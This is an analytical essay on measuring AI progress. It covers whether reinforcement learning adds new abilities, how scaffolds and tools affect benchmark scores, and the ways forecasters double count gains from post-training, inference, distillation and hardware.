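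Lucky guesses could distort this test, since a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school word problems. The base model solved 25 of them, 24 with at least one valid chain of thought. The RL-trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with a valid chain. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

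They also found that base models assigned high probability to solutions written by their RL versions, though they checked only two problems. However, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, by training on its solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation seems to add abilities, while the RL in these experiments mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a later study of a small model, supports this interpretation. It examined 29 school word problems that the model got right only after RL. The base model could also solve all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training also improved reasoning somewhat.

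Other studies found that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. ProRL, a 2025 project described by Khatri and colleagues, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. In one set of experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that RL reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts on most mathematics benchmarks, but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved.

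They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each question before and after RL. The trained model used fewer strategies per question on average, 2.66, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

A strategy missing from 16 answers might appear in the next thousand, so this doesn't prove that the model has a new ability. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, RL can produce both wider and narrower coverage just by changing how often a model chooses each existing strategy. If a working strategy appears once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it. If RL makes it appear once in 100, the test will almost certainly find it. The model then seems to have gained an ability, although it already had the strategy before RL.

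Chess allows a closer look because researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. It also made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why the larger models gained little when they had 16 attempts.

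The answer therefore depends on how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually solve a problem given an astronomical number of attempts. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts a realistic limit, which is reasonable for short mathematics problems but less so for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish about once in 38,000 attempts, so the whole task is beyond its ability in practice even though each step is not. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will finish 37% of the time.

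"Unhobbling" describes short RL runs well when they train on problems that the base model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. It fits less well when RL makes a nearly impossible task routine, especially if that takes a lot of compute.

### The growing share of training compute

The first reasoning models gained a great deal from very little extra training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly 10x without losing performance. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, and match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

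This explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, problems to train on and time, while competitors were gaining ground. It post-trained a smaller model instead.

The article predicted that this would be temporary. It cites an estimate that companies could increase compute for reasoning training by 10x every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months and be ten times as large after a year. From then on, tripling it would nearly triple the whole training budget.

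The published figures show large increases, though they are too scattered to establish a trend. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's RL compute for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. xAI showed a chart in July 2025 suggesting that Grok 4's RL compute was about equal to its pre-training compute.

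The clearest figure from 2026 comes from Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the compute for the model went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5. Cursor doesn't give a separate figure for RL, and additional training can include more text prediction, so 85% is an upper limit for RL's share. Lambert (2026) observes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pre-training did by early 2023.

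Some evidence also supports spending a growing share of compute on RL. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share for RL rises with the total compute budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Those percentages may not apply to large language models.

RL's share also depends on whether an analyst counts operations or GPU-hours. Chips often complete fewer operations per hour in RL than in pre-training, because the model spends much of the time generating answers one token at a time. If RL completes a quarter as many operations per GPU-hour as pre-training, a developer who divides GPU-hours equally between them uses 20% of the operations for RL.

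As developers use more compute for RL, more of the gain from reasoning training belongs under compute. The table shows a hypothetical developer that keeps pre-training compute fixed at 100 units while increasing RL compute. The third column gives the pre-training compute that would produce the same performance without reasoning training.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Equivalent pre-training compute | Efficiency gain, counting only pre-training | Efficiency gain, counting all training |
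|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,000 | 10x | 9.9x |
| 100 | 200 | 2,000 | 20x | 10x |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,000 | 40x | 3.6x |

Leaving out RL compute hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row it makes a 3.6x efficiency gain look like 40x. The efficiency gain falls from the second row to the third even though the model improves, because each extra unit of RL compute improves it less.

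If all training compute is included, the arrival of reasoning training in 2024 counts mostly as algorithmic efficiency, and later increases in RL budgets count mostly as compute. Inference compute needs its own entry, because the same score is a different achievement when it takes 30 times as many tokens. "Unhobbling" can still describe where an ability came from, but it shouldn't be added to the total, because the other entries already include its gains.

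## Where tool use and scaffolding belong

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, so measuring its effect means comparing two different models. Researchers can measure the effect of tools and scaffolds more cleanly by giving one finished model the same tasks twice and changing only the program around it. Any difference in the scores then comes from the tools, the scaffold or chance, and it passes the weights test because the weights are the same in both runs.

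The researcher still has to check whether other conditions changed. A scaffold that has the model propose eight actions at every step and keeps the best one also uses more inference compute. Two scaffolds may also include different tools, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

### METR's tests of GPT-4

The agent results that Aschenbrenner cited as evidence for unhobbling combine changes to the weights with changes to the scaffold. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering questions that need online research. Aschenbrenner's summary treats the rise in performance from 20% to nearly 40% as a single step, but METR's report makes it possible to separate the contributions of the weights and the scaffold.

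| Agent | What changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, basic scaffold | | 5% |
| First release (March 2023), basic scaffold | Weights | about 20% |
| June 2023 update, basic scaffold | Weights | 30% |
| June 2023 update with better prompts, more tools and a reward model | Scaffold, plus a second trained model | 38% |

OpenAI's post-training therefore accounts for about 25 of the 33 points. METR's work on the agent added the other 8, a gain that was not statistically significant. Those 8 points are not purely a scaffold effect, because the final agent also used a reward model, which METR had made by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings. At each step, the agent generated eight possible actions, and the reward model chose among them. The weights of the model proposing the actions stayed the same, but the reward model added a second set of weights with extra training.

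These results are better evidence for post-training than for scaffolding, though METR may have overestimated the effect of post-training. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought more work would probably have raised the model's score. They also found that adding software around a model can lower its score, since two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

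METR (2026) later tested whether commercial coding scaffolds outperform its own. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a plain loop where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates and rates several actions before each step. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than the plain loop 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial scaffolds may have shown no clear advantage because they are mostly for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone.

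### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to the *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

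The two setups differ in what information they carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier model, explains that the standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that it fits in the model's context.

| Model and games | Standard setup | Setup with retained reasoning and compaction |
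|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games (OpenAI's own test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score | 7.8% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, official best scores | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, official scores | 70.3% | 100% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the gaps show that memory handling alone can change a score greatly. Extra inference compute doesn't explain the gaps. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $26,000 on the standard setup and $17,000 on the adapted one. On cases the model solved with both setups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens.

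More thinking didn't make up for the lost memory either. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, well above its best score on the standard one. A model at that setting should have little reasoning to retain, so retained reasoning may not be the whole explanation. ARC Prize changed both features together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

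The gap is also hard to interpret when the adapted score is near the top of the scale. It shrank from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the adapted score had almost no room to rise, so any improvement on the standard setup would have narrowed the gap, even if memory handling mattered as much as before.

The gap also doesn't show that scaffolding produced most of the recent progress on this benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports, including TNW's own, that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the setups differed. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. If an analyst changes the model first and then the setup, the new model accounts for about 55 of the 92 points and the new setup for 37.

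OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which setup is fairer. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ted Sanders and Ilan Bigio objected that the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. They recommended testing models with the settings OpenAI uses in its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

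ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. This is sensible because tracking progress between models requires a setup that stays the same, while predicting what a model can do for its users requires the setup those users will have.

### Several models in several scaffolds

Testing one model in two setups can't show whether a scaffold would help other models, so several research teams have tested a range of models in a range of scaffolds. They disagree sharply about whether the model or the scaffold matters more.

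Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similarly capable. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software problems, twice each. The simplest scaffold could not retry failed steps or shorten a long history. The fullest could do both, and it also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were 2.5 to 5 points apart. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

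Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached the opposite conclusion with eight models and 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in a shared scaffold called Terminus-2 and in its own company's scaffold. After they adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds.

The choice of models explains much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, while Shi and colleagues included everything from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose Zhang and colleagues had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below GLM-5.1, one of their three, in every scaffold. The average variance between models would have risen from 2.4 to about 77, and the variance between scaffolds only from 18 to 21. Models would then have mattered 3.6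 times as much as scaffolds, even though every scaffold was just as useful as before. Neither ratio can serve as a general estimate of how much AI progress comes from scaffolding.

In a more balanced experiment, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the choice of model explained 58% of the variance in scores and the choice of scaffold 12%. Another 12% came from how well particular models suited particular scaffolds, and 18% from differences between repeated runs.

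The paper also examines how scaffolds affected the results. On two of the four kinds of task, the model had to produce a specific answer, and many runs ended without one. The share of runs with an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. But on questions that a model had answered in every scaffold, scores differed by just 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases. The scaffold mostly determined whether a model delivered an answer and had much less effect on how good the answer was, which fits the idea of unhobbling well.

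A large gap between scaffolds can come from one that works badly. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5 to 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39 points, because it scored only 26% in the Goose scaffold. It scored between 58% and 65% in five of the others, so describing the gap as a 39-point gain from good scaffolding would be misleading.

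The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern before testing five models on questions that require web research and reading files, but the most capable Claude model had the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder questions, at 28 points.

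That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so Starace's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the tools. Yao and colleagues' result is more convincing because they tested more models and scaffolds, but they ran each combination only once per task.

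Smaller experiments can produce large gaps partly by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but that gap amounts to four tasks out of 15.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 similar models, 3 scaffolds | 100 software problems | Variance between scaffolds 7.8 times that between models |
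| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 scaffolds | 274 general work tasks | Gaps of 5–9.5 points for nine models, 39 for one |
| Starace | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 139 research questions | Gap of up to 28 points for one model |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 varied models, 2 scaffolds each | 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks | Range between models 5.2 times that between scaffolds |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models, 5 scaffolds | 107 medical tasks | 58% of variance from models, 12% from scaffolds |

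Earlier leaderboard data also suggests that scaffolds have large effects. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2025 Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software problems with a scaffold built for such work and 34% with a general-purpose one.

### Tasks that are impossible without tools

All of these studies compare one scaffold with another, because a model without a scaffold can't open a file, click on a web page or make a move in a game. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the scaffold as a whole is therefore undefined.

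The measured benefit of a scaffold therefore depends on the baseline. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, mostly comparing specialised scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold. It notes that many of the specialised scaffolds would have looked much better against a baseline that couldn't use tools.

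A difference between two working scaffolds may still have a compute equivalent. On ARC-AGI-3, a model can partly make up for lost memory by taking better notes, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup. If more training would let a model do this, the adapted setup is equivalent to some finite amount of training compute. Estimating that amount would require testing a series of models that differ only in training compute, all on the standard setup.

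Gains from scaffolding can also be measured in cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by about 100x. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about 10x a year, so a 100x cut equals roughly two years of price declines. The saving is in inference, so it can't count toward effective compute.

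In the leaderboard data, scaffolds also explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. This result is less reliable than those from the crossed experiments because most of the leaderboard's scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good scaffold or an easy benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) identifies the same weakness in its own estimates of scaffold effects.

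### Tool use moves into training

Developers increasingly train models to work with tools and scaffolds, which makes even a fixed-weights comparison harder to interpret. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply or use a tool, to keep that reasoning in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. Only the adapted setup on ARC-AGI-3 recreates those conditions. The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect how poorly the standard setup matches the model's training. A model trained to rely on written notes might have a smaller gap.

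Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they changed one feature of a scaffold at a time. In one version, a model had to search for a tool and then run it through a special command. The models found the right tools but tried to call them directly by name, which the scaffold rejected. The open model Qwen3.6 did this in 95 of 96 runs on one set of tasks, and it used three times as many tokens to get the same score. A model that tends to call tools differently might not have needed the extra tokens.

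Companies that make both the model and the scaffold can fit each to the other. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their benchmarks, but they can't tell from their data whether joint training was the reason. In METR's tests, Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code, which suggests that any such advantage doesn't extend to all tasks.

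Once a model has been trained to use tools, taking them away no longer restores the earlier model's performance. The same applies to other scaffolding. Suppose an old model scores 20% in a plain scaffold and 40% in one that prompts it to plan and check its work. The developer then trains a new model to plan and check without being prompted, and it scores 45% in the plain scaffold and 50% in the elaborate one. The benefit of the elaborate scaffold has fallen from 20 points to 5, and without it the new model still scores 25 points higher than the old one. An analyst who once attributed the benefit of planning to scaffolding would now attribute most of it to post-training.

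Training can also make a scaffold look more valuable. If the new model had been trained only in the elaborate scaffold, it might score 60% there and 15% in the plain one. A fixed-weights comparison would then attribute 45 points to the scaffold, although the same scaffold raised the old model's score by only 20.

Tools and scaffolds added to a finished model fit best under unhobbling, as long as the analyst names the baseline scaffold and counts inference compute separately. Training a model to use them belongs with the rest of post-training, so the compute used for it counts as training compute, and any improvement in the training method counts as algorithmic efficiency.

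A developer could measure how much has moved from one category to the other by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with tools and one without, and running both in each scaffold. The difference between the two copies in the same scaffold would show the effect of training with tools. The difference between scaffolds for the copy trained without tools would show how much a scaffold helps a model that hasn't been trained to use it.

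## How one improvement gets counted twice

When developers train a model to do what a scaffold used to do, the gain moves from scaffolds to training. An analyst who then updates the figure for training but keeps the old figure for scaffolds counts the same gain twice. Similarly, when someone multiplies two figures that come from different methods, the product can be far too high even if each figure is right on its own.

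### Adding unhobbling to a rate that already includes it

Suppose a forecaster wants a single yearly rate for everything except compute. Loss-based studies give about 3x a year for pre-training methods, and Anthropic's informal figure for post-training is also 3x, so multiplying them gives about 9x a year. Multiplying is reasonable in principle, because a loss-based rate leaves out nearly all the benefit of post-training.

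The forecaster then replaces the loss-based 3x with Anson Ho's more recent best guess of 10x but keeps the separate 3x for post-training, which gives 30x a year. The 10x already includes post-training, so multiplying by 3x counts it again. Over four years, 10x a year compounds to 10,000x and 30x a year to 810,000x, so the extra 3x overstates progress 81-fold. That is about 1.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs), almost as much as the 2 OOMs that Aschenbrenner expected from algorithmic efficiency in the four years after GPT-4.

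This mistake is easy to make because Ho's newsletter post for Epoch AI contains both the 10x and Anthropic's 3x. Ho also writes that existing estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training, which could sound like a reason to add more. But the compute used for post-training, not its benefits, is most of what the benchmark studies leave out, and including that compute would lower their estimates.

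What a forecaster can add therefore depends on how the efficiency rate was estimated:

| Source of the efficiency rate | Unhobbling it already includes | What a separate term can add |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text | Almost none, apart from some benefit of longer context | Post-training, prompts, tools and scaffolds |
| Benchmark scores of finished models | Post-training, and any prompts or extra thinking used in the tests | Tools and scaffolds that the tests left out |
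| Time horizons of AI agents | Post-training, and the tools and scaffolds in the tests | Later improvements to scaffolds, if the trend was measured with a fixed one |

The same applies to MIRI's catch-up rates of 16x and 60x a year, which come from benchmark scores and include post-training.

A forecaster can also add a term for a new technique that the past trend doesn't reflect, but this should usually be a one-off factor. If reasoning training gave a 10x gain when it arrived, adding another 10x every year would assume an equally large invention every year. If the trend covers years with similar breakthroughs, it already allows for some future ones.

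*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes for an update to the AI 2027 forecast, applies this rule explicitly. One of its sources estimates that the post-training enhancements of 2020–2024 combined to give roughly 10x a year. The notes give this figure little weight and count such enhancements only "to the extent they aren't in other estimates". They also report an informal estimate from Ho that software accounts for about half of AI progress, compared with 35% on Epoch AI's website. The notes' author understood post-training to be the main reason for Ho's higher figure. Raising the 35% was legitimate if it left out post-training.

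### The falling price of 50% on MATH

Using prices to measure progress creates another overlap. Aschenbrenner charted the cost of scoring about 50% on the MATH benchmark to show how much algorithms had improved. He concluded that inference efficiency had improved by nearly 3 OOMs (1,000x) in less than two years.

| System | MATH score | Cost compared with the next system |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Minerva, 64 attempts per problem | 50.3% | 20x |
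| GPT-4, early 2023 | 52.9% | 30x |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 | 54.9% | |

The two steps multiply to 600x, or 2.8 OOMs, which Aschenbrenner rounds up to 1,000x. He chose cautious figures for the individual steps. GPT-4 cost 85 times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash per input token and 57 times as much per output token, but he used 30x in case Flash needed more tokens to reason through a problem.

The 20x step comes almost entirely from majority voting, which requires generating 64 solutions to each problem. The model needs to process the shared prompt only once, so this costs less than 64 times as much as one attempt. Aschenbrenner assumed that the prompt makes up two-thirds of the cost of a single attempt and the answer one-third, so 64 attempts cost 2/3 + 64/3 = 22 times as much as one, or roughly 20x. He left out a friend's estimate that Minerva's base model was also two to three times as expensive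 to run as GPT-4.

The chart therefore starts with a system that already relies on two post-training enhancements, majority voting and extra training on scientific text. The first step shows the saving from getting the same score with a single attempt by a stronger model. Part of that strength came from training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 3 to 15 times as much as the largest PaLM, the model on which Google built Minerva. Some of the saving in inference therefore came from using more training compute, which Aschenbrenner counts separately.

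Post-training probably contributed too. GPT-4 scored 42.5% before its release, below the 50% mark, and 52.9% later. OpenAI had finished pre-training before the first of these tests, so the rise must have come from further training, a different prompt or a different way of running the test.

Aschenbrenner credits GPT-4's next rise on the same benchmark, from about 50% to 72%, to post-training and lists it under unhobbling.

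The same kind of improvement is therefore counted as efficiency in one place and as unhobbling in another. The overlap could be large, because post-training raised GPT-4's score by about 20 points, while the three systems in the chart score within 5 points of each other. Without post-training, some of them might have needed to be much larger to reach 50%. Nobody has published the scores needed to work out how much larger.

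Aschenbrenner doesn't add the 1,000x to his totals. His figure of 1–2 OOMs for algorithmic efficiency comes mostly from other evidence, and he warns that savings in inference may not match savings in training. A reader would double count by raising the efficiency figure because of the chart while keeping a separate allowance for unhobbling. To isolate efficiency with such a chart, an analyst would have to compare base models using the same prompt and the same number of attempts. Otherwise the chart measures the combined effect of every category on price.

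### What else a falling price includes

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. This captures the cost of long chains of thought, which a comparison of token prices misses. They then fitted the equation

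log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

where t is time and the logit is the logarithm of a score's odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). The constant c shows how quickly the price of a given score changes. In the main analysis, they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and whose prices are therefore close to the cost of running them. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware prices to estimate algorithmic progress.

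| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Competition | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| Hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2x | 3.3x |

The factors in each column multiply to the total, so this method can't count a saving twice within its own calculation, but the factors' labels are less certain. A company charges the same per token for science and mathematics questions, so it is odd that competition seems to matter so much more in mathematics. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, in which case some of the 2.5x is technical progress.

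The hardware factor may also be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the source they cite describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. With that correction, algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond would be 3.5x. The choice of models is a bigger uncertainty. With every open-weight model in the sample, prices fell just 1.2x a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain.

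The researchers use "algorithmic" broadly. They say it can include better training data and distillation, and it also includes post-training because they hold benchmark scores fixed. A forecaster who multiplies the 3.2x rate by an unhobbling factor therefore counts the same improvement twice, as they would with any other benchmark-based rate.

Multiplying this rate by a rate for training efficiency would also be wrong. Suppose a new design matches an old model with half as many parameters and the same amount of training data. Training takes half the compute, and so does each answer. Multiplying the two savings gives 4x, but the developer's total compute for training and inference falls by only half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this by pooling the 3.2x with three estimates of training efficiency, which gives about 2.5x a year. It also counts doing the same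 task better as efficiency, and counts only the ability to do new tasks as capability.

Converting a price trend into a training trend is also unreliable. If developers always balanced model size and data in the standard way, training compute would grow with the square of model size, while the cost of each answer would grow in proportion to size. A price fall of 40x a year, the median in an earlier Epoch AI analysis, would then imply that training efficiency improved 1,600x a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* calls this figure obviously too large. Distillation and tuning models to benchmarks each explain much of the fall in price. Developers also train small models on far more data than is standard, which makes them cheap to run but doesn't save training compute.

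Forecasters can also count higher spending on inference twice, by attributing the whole rise in a benchmark score to better algorithms and then adding the effect of bigger inference budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. On the overall trend, a model scoring 50% would be followed a year later by one scoring 79%. At a fixed cost, the later model would score 66%.

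### Reinforcement learning as both compute and unhobbling

When Aschenbrenner wrote that unhobbling often uses only a fraction of pre-training compute, it hardly mattered whether an analyst included that fraction in the compute total. It began to matter with reasoning training, which Amodei described in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 as a new kind of scaling. He wrote that raising spending on reinforcement learning (RL) from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

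An analyst can now count RL twice, as an increase in training compute and as unhobbling. The hypothetical developer from the discussion of reasoning training keeps pre-training compute at 100 units and raises RL compute from 1 unit to 1,000. Total training compute grows 10.9x, from 101 to 1,100 units. The model improves as much as it would have with 4x more pre-training compute.

If the analyst enters 10.9x under compute and 4x under unhobbling, the product is about 44x, which is 11 times too high. There are two consistent ways to get the right answer:

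- **Counting only pre-training compute:** compute stays the same, and the whole 4x goes under post-training.
- **Counting all training compute:** compute grows 10.9x, and efficiency falls from 9.9x to 3.6x, or to 0.37 times its earlier value. The product is again 4x.

Efficiency falls in the second version because of the diminishing returns to RL compute, even if methods stay the same or improve.

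Inference compute can also be counted twice. Aschenbrenner suggested that letting models think with 10,000 times as many tokens might be worth about 3 OOMs of pre-training compute, and he classed this as a possible unhobbling. He based the estimate on experiments with the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. A forecast with a separate entry for inference compute should put those 3 OOMs there and leave them out of unhobbling.

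### Distillation and the teacher's compute

When a small "student" model is trained by distillation from a larger "teacher", compute figures usually cover only the student. Ho's post for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute makes this look like an efficiency gain of more than 30x, but training DistilBERT this way required training BERT first, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute.

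The teacher's compute is then counted twice, once in the growth of the largest training runs and again as the student's apparent efficiency. Suppose a lab trains a teacher with 10²⁵ FLOP and a student nearly matches it with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula for effective compute gives A = 33, which suggests that another 10²⁵ FLOP run would now be equivalent to one of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the lab has no stronger teacher to use in that run. As Ho points out, distillation lowers the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without raising the level that the largest run can reach.

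How much this distorts the estimates depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after they were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. This distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA Diamond score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH, compared with 97% for R1, but only 34% on GPQA, compared with 72% for R1. Across a broad range of tasks, the article's best guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, though it calls the evidence weak.

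Counting the compute the teacher uses to write examples would hardly help. According to the article, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Generating them would take roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. Nearly all the missing compute went into training the teacher.

There is no single correct way to divide the teacher's training compute among its students. If training a teacher takes 100 units of compute and training each student takes 3, then a teacher and one student take 103 units, but a teacher and ten students take 130, or 13 per student. An analyst studying progress at the frontier can avoid the problem by leaving out distilled models, as *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* recommends. This is hard because companies don't always disclose distillation. For example, Ho thinks there is some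 chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

For questions about catching up, the student's cost is the right one to use, because a group that can already query a strong model doesn't have to pay to train that model. A commenter on MIRI's catch-up estimate made the related point that loss-based rates are too low for this purpose because they leave out distillation and post-training.

It is less clear whether distillation can keep prices falling year after year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason inference gets about 3x cheaper each year. A commenter replied that inventing distillation should give a single large gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that better teachers make better students of any given size. A 40-billion-parameter student of a newer teacher might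 then match a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size. On Byrnes's account, part of the yearly fall in price comes from growth in the compute used for the teachers, so multiplying the fall in price by the growth of frontier compute would again count that compute twice.

### Hardware utilisation and Amodei's 4x a year

The last overlap is between algorithms and the chips that run them. Amodei guessed that progress makes AI training about 4x more efficient each year. He defines a 2x "compute multiplier" as an improvement that lets a company get the same result for $5 million instead of $10 million. These multipliers include better model designs and better ways of running a model on its hardware. He adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. An earlier figure of 1.68x a year, from a 2020 paper by his team, left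 out these hardware-related gains.

Amodei measures savings in dollars, so his rate already includes improvements in hardware and should be multiplied by growth in spending. Suppose spending on training grows 3x a year and each dollar buys 1.3x more operations each year, so compute in FLOP grows 3.9x. Multiplying growth in spending by Amodei's rate of 4x gives 12x a year. Multiplying growth in FLOP by the same rate gives 15.6x, which counts the hardware improvement twice. Over four years, this mistake inflates the total by a factor of about 2.9.

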